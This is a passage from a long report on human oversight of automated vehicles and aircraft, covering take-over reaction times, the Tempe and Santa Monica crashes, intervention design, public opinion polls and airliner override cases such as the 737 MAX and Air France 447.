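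The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly because the tasks differed. In one experiment, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake at a bright red stop sign. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In urgent conditions, such as a collision eight seconds or less away, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison between studies.

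| Comparison | Average change in mean take-over time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 s slower | More than five |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | 1.33 s slower | More than five |
| Eyes closed, against staying alert | 1.19 s slower | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic, against none | 0.49 s slower | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 s slower | More than five |
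| Predictable request, against unexpected | 0.54 s faster | Five or fewer |
| Any request, against none | 0.58 s faster | More than five |
| Second take-over, against first | 1.00 s faster | More than five |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster | Five or fewer |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds that a driver needs when she is holding a phone or tablet. A hands-free visual task added much less time, which suggests that part of the delay comes from having to put something down.

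These figures probably overstate drivers' ability in some ways. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a take-over request, so in most of the experiments drivers did not have to notice the problem themselves. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that participants knew they were in an experiment and that an average conceals slow individuals, who matter because collisions are outliers. The analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as quick.

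Data from manufacturers, however, show faster take-overs. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, one of which reported 1,143 take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the pooled figure, although the two datasets may differ in their drivers and events as well as in the use of real cars.

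Liang and colleagues found no single take-over time that fits all situations. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a car that allows only the average time leaves many drivers with too little. Allowing much more time can also fail, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Outcomes seem to improve as the time allowed rises above what the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. The researchers propose that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, which they call promising but in need of further study.

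Zhang and colleagues summarise one earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that said 10 seconds seemed adequate. A car on a motorway may well be able to predict 10 seconds ahead that its lane markings will end, but it can't predict that early that a child will run out from behind a parked van. Handing control to a person is therefore a reasonable plan for limits the car can predict, but a poor one for sudden events in a city street.

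### Tempe, March 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, although the operator at the wheel had every control she needed to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes. That is well under Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention, but attention can fail sooner.

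The operator had been looking down towards her mobile phone, which she had placed by the centre console. According to the NTSB, she looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it, when the vehicle was travelling at 39 mph. She responded faster than the typical participant in a take-over experiment, but too late for the steering to have any effect.

Investigators found that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. The average of 2.72 seconds from the pooled studies falls within that range, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of avoiding her. The operator spent 34 per cent of the trip looking away from the road. In the last three minutes she glanced away 23 times, or about once every eight seconds.

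The software had detected Herzberg several seconds before the operator looked up, but the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled, according to KQED. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and was not designed to account for jaywalkers. When it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to brake safely and avoid her. Bainbridge thought only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds, as this one did, but Uber relied on the operator to respond.

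Under the four conditions, the operator had causal power because the wheel and brakes worked, but she lacked knowledge of the danger because she wasn't looking. It is less clear whether she also lacked self-control or fitting intentions. If her attention drifted because the task was dull, that suggests a failure of self-control. Police later concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show, which looks more like a choice. Sterz and colleagues allow that learned carelessness can be a failure of either self-control or intentions.

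The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment was a contributing factor. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that Uber banned mobile devices at the wheel and had a policy of spot-checking logs and in-car video, but couldn't give investigators any record of whether or when it had checked for phone use.

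### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, says that she got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

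The NTSB describes no human action on Waymo's side until after the collision, when a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services. The agent later gave the taxi directions to move from the traffic lane to the kerb.

A remote supervisor probably could not have prevented the impact, even if she had been watching only this taxi. With the delays and reaction time of the earlier example, the taxi would have gone about 15 metres at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) before her command reached the brakes. The preliminary report doesn't say how far away the girl was when she came into view, but a child who steps out from between two vehicles is often closer than that.

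Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed, but the NTSB's preliminary account includes no such comparison and no impact speed. The estimate also concerns a driver at the wheel, who would not have had to wait for a video signal.

Someone could have made more difference beforehand by choosing a lower speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 10 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs at 17 mph. The taxi was in a 25 mph zone, some 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, is examining whether the taxi was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The regulator is also examining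 what Waymo did after the impact, when the company's remote staff were involved.

### Emergency stops and smaller interventions

The agent's instruction to move to the kerb did something a stop button can't do. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which shuts a system down until somebody restarts it, from an intervention, which changes the system's behaviour for a while and then lets it carry on. He reserves "intervention" for the temporary kind, although an emergency stop is also an intervention in the ordinary sense.

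Herrmann's main example is a lorry's brake assistant, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it on again, so they lose its protection when they need it. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is back on.

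A person can also intervene by taking over the fine control or by changing a limit for one case. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while small children walk past, steer it herself for a moment, or tell it to turn further away from a tree. Herrmann ranks six levels of intervention by mental effort, and the more demanding ones involve experiments, rules for future cases, or side effects on several systems at once. He derived the ranking from theory, not experiments, but probably only the easiest levels are usable when a person has a few seconds to act.

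The consequences of stopping a system affect how quickly people decide to intervene. Herrmann observes that people tend to let a process run rather than press an emergency button if pressing it means an expensive interruption and a slow restart. A supervisor who can slow a vehicle to walking pace for ten seconds has less to lose by acting on a suspicion than one who must shut it down.

Stopping some systems is dangerous. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision its supervisor feared, and in a tunnel fire the car's passengers need it to keep moving. Cutting off a faulty section of a power grid may protect the equipment but leave a hospital on its emergency generator.

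Whether a stationary car is in a safe state therefore depends on where it is and what else is happening. It was right for the Santa Monica taxi to stop at once and then to move a few minutes later. A remote supervisor needs some way to get a stopped vehicle out of the road, even if she never steers it.

### Remedies for inattention

Warnings that people can hear or feel have some of the best results. In comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, though few studies tested this. An alert can help only if the machine has detected the danger. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" for rare events that an operator must notice quickly, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people.

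Practice also helps. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, but that gain came within one experiment and may fade over months of uneventful driving. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that encountering a system's errors in training helps people spot those errors later, but they caution that the benefits of such measures have been inconsistent. Simulator training cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

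Another approach is to leave people part of the work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided four jobs (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) between person and computer in various ways. They tested thirty people in simulated trials in which the automation failed several times. Research of this kind suggests that sharing a task can improve performance both in normal running and after a failure. Bainbridge proposed the simpler measure of a short period of manual control in every shift. Neither approach transfers easily to a remote employee responsible for dozens of taxis, since she can't take a turn at driving each of them.

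Some remedies have failed or backfired. Plants have long required operators to keep a log to make them look at the instruments, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators awake, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. In one experiment she describes, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

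A machine can also be designed to alert a person only when its uncertainty is high. Sterz and colleagues describe classifiers that produce a set of possible answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. If the set has one member, the machine proceeds without a person, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, the person and machine together are more accurate when the person must choose from that set. The method spares people most of the dull cases, but it doesn't alert them when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In Tempe, where the software couldn't classify Herzberg consistently, an alert triggered by that uncertainty might have given the operator several more seconds.

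The design of the job may matter too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and theories of work design to suggest that supervisors may be more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work motivating and satisfying. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests or bad intentions. Holding supervisors accountable for their decisions may also make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it could have the opposite effect. A supervisor who has to file a report after every override, and expects to have no good explanation, may let a doubtful decision stand.

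After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing risk and operator inattentiveness before they test automated vehicles on public roads. The board can only recommend this because, as AZPM notes, it has no regulatory authority. A plan would at least require a company to explain how it will check whether its operators are watching, which Uber could not show it had done.

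## What passengers and pedestrians expect

Passengers and pedestrians need different things from a person who can intervene. A robotaxi passenger has chosen the ride and can usually call the company from her seat, though she cannot steer. Elaine Herzberg and the girl in Santa Monica were both on foot when autonomous vehicles hit them, and neither had agreed to share the road with one.

A passenger who sees smoke ahead needs a control that stops the car and lets her out. If the car has stopped but the doors won't open, a stop button won't help, and she needs someone to answer her call and unlock them. Go.Compare (2026), an insurance comparison site, surveyed 2,000 British adults about driverless taxis and found that getting locked in was among their top concerns. If she collapses, someone else has to notice and send the car to a hospital. After a crash, she will want to know who is responsible.

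A cyclist beside the same taxi has no screen to press and may not know which company runs it. Mostly she needs the car to see her and brake. If it blocks her way, she needs to reach someone who can move it. What helps one group can also harm the other. A stop button on the outside of the car would help a pedestrian in danger, but it would also let any stranger stop the car and keep its passenger there.

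### Fear, refusal and the wish to take over

Someone can be afraid of driverless cars and still ride in them, or be unafraid and still want a steering wheel. Polls often measure only one of these attitudes. In January 2025, the American motoring organisation AAA interviewed more than 1,000 US drivers about both fear and refusal to ride. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61 per cent were nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, and CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* reports that 53 per cent would not ride in one. At least 8 per cent were therefore nervous but had not ruled it out. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13 per cent would trust such a vehicle, up from 9 per cent the year before.

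In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be "to be a passenger in a fully driverless car", defined as one with no human driver on board. About 68 per cent were apparently unwilling. YouGov did not specify whether anyone could control the car remotely, so people who said no may have been objecting to the lack of a driver on board, or to a car they imagined nobody could stop.

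Several American polls used other questions. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports a Pew Research Center question about comfort. Marist Poll asked people how likely they were to try a self-driving taxi, and YouGov asked them to choose between taxis with and without a driver. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a national transport survey with a direct question about taking control.

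| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Marist, July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | 56% not very or not at all likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,002 US adults | Comfort in a driverless taxi under various conditions | 53% not comfortable under any circumstances |
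| YouGov, August 2025 | The same people | Choice of taxi at the same price and convenience | 78% human driver, 9% driverless |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Being able to take manual control if something goes wrong | 74% want it |

The last row comes closest to showing that people want someone to be able to intervene, but it concerns an override by the rider, not by a remote employee. It is also easy to agree with because it mentions no trade-off. Mentioning a higher fare, or the chance that a startled passenger would steer into a wall, might have changed some answers. Some taxis also couldn't offer this override, since those of the American company Zoox have no steering wheel.

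Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a similar finding by the research firm Cox Automotive, that most Americans want the option of taking the wheel. Among people who had never ridden in a driverless taxi, 61 per cent were uncomfortable without a human driver, and 64 per cent would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a survey in which 84 per cent opposed removing the driver or safety operator from robotaxis. This is the most direct evidence that people want someone on board, but it is weaker than the rest because the survey focused on Tesla, and people's opinions of the company may have affected their answers.

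Attitudes vary a good deal between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy. Auto Express's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives comparable figures of 63 per cent for the United States and 44 per cent for Singapore. It presents the British figure as unease about driverless cars "being allowed on UK roads", but its table is about riding in one.

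Many Londoners who don't expect to ride in driverless taxis evidently don't mind if others do. In June 2026, YouGov questioned 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA). According to the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42 per cent opposed the use of driverless taxis in London, while only 29 per cent thought they were likely to use one.

### People outside the vehicle

In the survey that Batur and Pendyala describe, 22 per cent of Americans felt comfortable walking or cycling near an autonomous vehicle, and 25 per cent felt comfortable riding alone in one. Yet between a fifth and a quarter said they would be more ready to step out in front of a self-driving car than one with a human driver, because they trusted the programming to stop the car.

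Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found more alarm. In its poll of 2,023 US adults in March 2026, 81 per cent were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, 79 per cent agreed that there should be safety standards for the remote staff who guide them, and 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, and people rarely oppose safety standards when asked about them. Even so, the 79 per cent result is unusual because it concerns the people behind the vehicle. It suggests that the public wants those people to be competent, which is different from wanting them to be there at all.

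Pedestrians normally make eye contact with a driver before stepping off the kerb, and the driver may wave them across. Engineers have tried to replace these signals with external displays on autonomous vehicles, such as text panels, strips of light and images projected onto the road. Tener, Lanir and Boker, in *You, Me, and the AV*, note that these displays make people feel safer and improve their decisions about when to cross, but that researchers have mostly tested them in simple scenes, typically with one pedestrian and one slowly approaching car.

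A display shows the pedestrian what the car is about to do, but she can't use it to reply. Tener and colleagues propose several ways to connect her to the remote operator instead. The car could show live video of the operator on its windscreen, so that the two can talk as on a video call. The operator could announce over a loudspeaker that the car is about to pass an obstacle on the left, while the car projects its planned path onto the road. The operator could also type a message for the car to display, or speak one for it to translate. Tener and colleagues also suggest putting a button on the taxi's body so that somebody whose own vehicle is blocked can speak to the operator.

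Nobody has yet evaluated these proposals. Tener and colleagues ask, among other things, whether people would trust a face more than a line of text, how much the conversations would distract the operator, and who would be responsible if a pedestrian misunderstood a message. The call button could also help only when an operator has time to respond. Someone about to be hit by a car in two seconds could not benefit from it, but it could help a neighbour who can't get out of her drive or an ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled taxi.

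### Aircraft without pilots

The best-known figures on pilotless aircraft are old, and come from a study by the Swiss bank UBS that Nusca (2017) reported in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated*. UBS estimated that removing pilots could save airlines as much as $35 billion a year. In its survey of 8,000 people, according to IBTimes UK, 54 per cent were unwilling to fly in a plane without a pilot and 17 per cent were happy to. Among those aged 18 to 24, 27 per cent were happy to.

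Another older survey, reported in AirlineRatings' *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft*, found that more than 80 per cent of the same age group were willing to fly on an autonomous plane. Differences in the questions or the samples probably explain most of that gap. Fewer than one in ten respondents knew how much of a flight the autopilot already handles. When told that a pilot had controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight, 36 per cent said they would feel safer on an autonomous plane. This information was rather one-sided, because pilots are still on the loop for the rest of the flight.

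The word "pilotless" also covers both aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground and aircraft that nobody can control, so the UBS figures cannot separate how much passengers value a pilot's presence from how much they value the power to intervene. A researcher could measure each by describing the same flight with the pilot on board, on the ground or absent. The difference in willingness to fly between the first two versions would show the value of the pilot's presence, and the difference between the last two would show the value of the power to intervene.

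*Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* (Ryan, 2026) reports that student pilots' willingness to fly did not change significantly with how nearby unmanned aircraft were controlled. The survey was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Student pilots also fly their own aircraft themselves, and pilots' views on automation in their own cockpits are a separate subject.

In an earlier YouGov poll on passenger drones, small aircraft that would carry people without a pilot, some 79 per cent of US adults said they would have to be able to take control before they would consider boarding. Presumably few of them knew how to fly, so taking control would have done little to keep most of them safe. They may have pictured something easier than flying, such as a button that makes the drone land.

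Better evidence may come from Europe. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is preparing a public survey on five uses of AI, including drones that land themselves and airliners that taxi between runway and terminal without a pilot. One question is whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The agency will still require every system, however popular, to pass certification.

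### Why people might want a person there

Perhaps people expect a human to cope better with events nobody planned for. When the Greater London Authority let Londoners choose up to three concerns about driverless taxis, 48 per cent chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations, making it the most common concern. Only 28 per cent chose the absence of a human driver. In a survey by the insurer Allianz, described in Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars*, 74 per cent of British respondents worried that the cars might be unsafe in unpredictable situations, as did 71 per cent in France and 69 per cent in Germany.

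These figures show that people doubt the software, but not that they believe a person would do better. A Londoner who fears unexpected situations might be satisfied with a more capable car. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two. Of more than 1,000 UK drivers, 73 per cent would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. But they were rating themselves, and might have less trust in a stranger watching through a camera.

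People may also want judgement about when to break a rule. For *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) held two workshops and surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain about an urban self-driving bus service. The workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. When survey respondents had to choose, they preferred that the vehicle break a rule rather than cause an injury. People who want the rules obeyed unless that would hurt someone are asking for discretion, which many of them probably associate with a human being.

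Safety cannot be the whole explanation, though. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes an American survey in which 53 per cent said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42 per cent would still refuse even if assured that the taxis were 100 per cent safe. Some of them presumably didn't believe the assurance. Others may have objected for reasons that no supervisor could address, such as the loss of drivers' jobs. More than 60 per cent of Britons in YouGov's eight-country study expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs.

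A wish for control for its own sake would explain some of what remains. The clearest evidence is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants earned money for accurate forecasts, for example of students' standardised test scores, and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They knew the model was imperfect. Many more of them chose it when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result.

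People who could adjust the model's forecasts by only a couple of percentile points were about as willing to use it as those who could adjust them by ten. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot.

If the same is true of passengers, a taxi company could reassure them with fairly modest controls, such as a button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place. A button that hardly does anything could also reassure them, but it would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. However, the experiments involved forecasts, with small sums at stake, no time pressure and no risk of injury. They are good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to rely on a machine, but they can't show that it would satisfy someone in a car heading towards a flooded underpass.

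A more speculative reason is that passengers want the pilot to share their risk. A pilot on board has her own life at stake, which reassures passengers that she cares about the outcome. A pilot on the ground might be equally skilled and conscientious, but a crash wouldn't endanger her. This would help to explain why people object to removing staff from a vehicle even when someone can still control it remotely. The polls offer little support for this explanation, because passengers may want a person on board for other reasons: she can see more, respond without the delay of a remote link, and help with things other than driving.

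There is better evidence that people want somebody to be answerable. Reed and colleagues found broad support for a clear legal framework and for protecting all road users equally. Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* reports that a clear majority of the 1,540 people BMG Research surveyed in Great Britain in March 2026 wanted government and regulators to act before driverless taxi services expand. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. None of this requires a human on the loop, since a company can be liable for a car that nobody could stop. An employee with a stop button may also become a convenient person to blame.

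### What people do when the taxi arrives

Many people now ride in autonomous vehicles, although majorities tell pollsters they would avoid them. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, about five times as many as a year earlier. Estimates of how many Americans have tried one differ widely. Pew put the share at 5 per cent in February 2026, and Batur and Pendyala put it at 7 per cent soon afterwards. Cox later put it at 18 per cent, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. The services grew in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the gap, so Cox probably surveyed a different kind of sample or counted rides differently.

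People who have ridden in an autonomous vehicle are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72 per cent of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, against 21 per cent of non-riders. Part of this difference must be self-selection, because those who most dislike the idea don't ride. Marketplace reports that 83 per cent of Cox's riders said their opinion had improved after a ride. This is better evidence that riding changes opinions, although it relies on riders' memories of their earlier views and covers only people who were willing to try.

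The wish to take over does not fade in the same way. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had never ridden were just as likely to want manual control as those who had. Riders thus feel comfortable in cars they cannot drive and still want to be able to drive them, but they do not make this a condition of riding. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don't fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* measures this difference between what people say they would do and how comfortable they feel. It also found that 37 per cent saw having fewer awkward or unwanted interactions with drivers as an advantage.

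Driverless metros have a longer record. Copenhagen's has run since 2002, and Singapore opened its first driverless line in 2003. In a somewhat older survey, the law firm Kennedys found that only 31 per cent of people in the UK were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains. This surprised the firm because London has had automated trains since the 1960s. But those trains carry staff: a Victoria line train has an operator in the cab, and a Docklands Light Railway train has an attendant who can drive it if necessary. Londoners have had decades to get used to automation with a person on board, but respondents were asked about something different.

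The same survey covered six places, and London Loves Business gives the share of people in each who were somewhat or very comfortable.

| Place | Driverless trains | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| China | 59% | 55% |
| Singapore | 58% | 29% |
| Australia | 36% | 25% |
| Hong Kong | 32% | 15% |
| UK | 31% | 23% |
| US | 28% | 25% |

Singaporeans were twice as comfortable with driverless trains as with driverless taxis, as one would expect if using unstaffed trains teaches people to accept them. Hong Kong also has driverless lines, and its residents were also twice as comfortable with the trains as with the taxis, but fewer than a third were comfortable with either, which fits that explanation less well. Trains are also an easier case for reasons unrelated to familiarity. They run on their own tracks, usually with no pedestrians or cyclists in the way, and a train stopped in a station is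 normally safe.

People might accept having no staff on board because they can still reach someone. A metro passenger can press an intercom and speak to a control room, and a Waymo passenger can call the company's support staff from the car. Being able to reach someone who can unlock the doors also eases much of the fear of getting locked in. But people may equally accept these services because the rides are smooth, cheap or private, or because the first few went well. None of the polls compared a service whose passengers can call for help with one whose passengers can't. A taxi company could test this by telling some customers, before they book, how quickly its staff answer calls, and then comparing how many of them book with how many of the other customers do.

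## Pilots and the authority to override automation

Airliners already carry trained people who can take over from the software, which is what many people in those polls asked for. Aviation also has unusually good records of what happens when a crew needs to take over. Official accident reports reconstruct, often to the second, what a crew knew, what they could do and how long they had.

### How an airliner divides control

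Pilots usually fly by hand for a few minutes after take-off and again shortly before landing. The autopilot flies the rest, with the pilots on the loop. The *pilot flying* manages the aircraft's path, while the *pilot monitoring* handles the radio and checks what her colleague does. She is in effect on the loop for him as well, because she can take the controls if he makes a serious mistake.

Disconnecting the autopilot doesn't remove all the automation. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers still do this when she flies by hand, so engineers can program them to limit her commands. This is called *flight-envelope protection*. The envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which the aircraft flies safely. One important limit is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which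 the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

Airbus sets hard limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do. In normal operation, an A320 or A330 won't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, two and a half times the force of gravity, whatever the pilot does with her sidestick. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, have soft limits. If a pilot banks a 777 past 35 degrees, the control wheel resists, but she can bank further by applying more force.

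Hard limits help a pilot who has to react fast. If a mountain appears ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the best climb the wing can give, without judging how much is too much. Soft limits let a pilot exceed them in an emergency, when damaging the aircraft is better than losing it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, which permanently bent the wings, and landed safely in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have killed everyone on board, although a hard limit on bank might well have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

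Hard limits also depend on good data. When the computers detect unreliable sensor data, an Airbus drops from *normal law* to *alternate law*, which lacks some of the protections. A pilot may therefore lose those protections just when something else has gone wrong.

### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft, both Boeing 737 MAX 8s. The MAX 8 was a new version of an old design, with largely conventional controls. Its new engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail.

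MCAS took its data from one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A pilot could counter each push with the trim switches on her control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after she let go. To keep it from restarting, she had to flip two cut-out switches between the seats. Pulling back on the column halted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not halt MCAS.

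The Lion Air crew had working cut-out switches but had never heard of the software, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered it more than twenty times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The flight lasted about eleven minutes, and throughout it the captain's column shook with a stall warning set off by the same faulty sensor, which also triggered alerts about speed and altitude. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and respond correctly within seconds.

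A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. A crew could therefore stop MCAS without knowing it existed, though one success hardly justifies Boeing's assumption. The earlier crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the stall warning nor the switches, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

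By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the switches. The crew flipped them, but the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the accident to MCAS, while the American and French agencies that assisted them objected that the final report paid too little attention to how the crew had managed speed and thrust. These explanations are compatible. The crew had an override, but it became less useful as the aircraft accelerated, and nobody had trained them for that.

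Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading. It also limits how far it moves the stabiliser, so pilots can now counter it by pulling on the column, which is the action they would try first.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how the autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes after the first false values, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

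The computers normally used the average of two angle-of-attack readings and compared both with a third. If one of the two suddenly jumped, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false spike, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

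The crew knew that something was badly wrong, but not that a computer was about to put the aircraft into a dive. They had already turned off the autopilot, which was the obvious override, but this gave them no control over the protection software. They also did not have time to prevent the first pitch-down, which was over about as fast as a person can react. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

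Afterwards, the crew returned the aircraft to its previous altitude and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia because they judged that it might dive again. They landed about fifty minutes after the first pitch-down. The ATSB called their responses timely and appropriate. As with the taxi in Santa Monica, a human on the loop could not prevent the harm but could keep it from getting worse.

Better design could have prevented the harm, but the designers missed the weakness despite a careful process that included reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment. It caused trouble once in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for this fault, which required a pilot to recognise the problem and respond. It later rewrote the algorithm, which now works even if nobody in the cockpit notices the fault.

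### Air France 447

Eight months later, another A330 crashed after its software handed control back to the pilots. Air France flight 447 was over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the controls dropped to alternate law, and the protection against stalling disappeared. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

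The crew had the means to recover, because the engines and controls worked throughout. They also had time. The airspeed readings were at first unreliable for less than a minute, and the pilots would probably have come through safely if they had held the aircraft's attitude and thrust. But they did not understand the situation. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it, and nobody lowered the nose far enough for long enough to recover.

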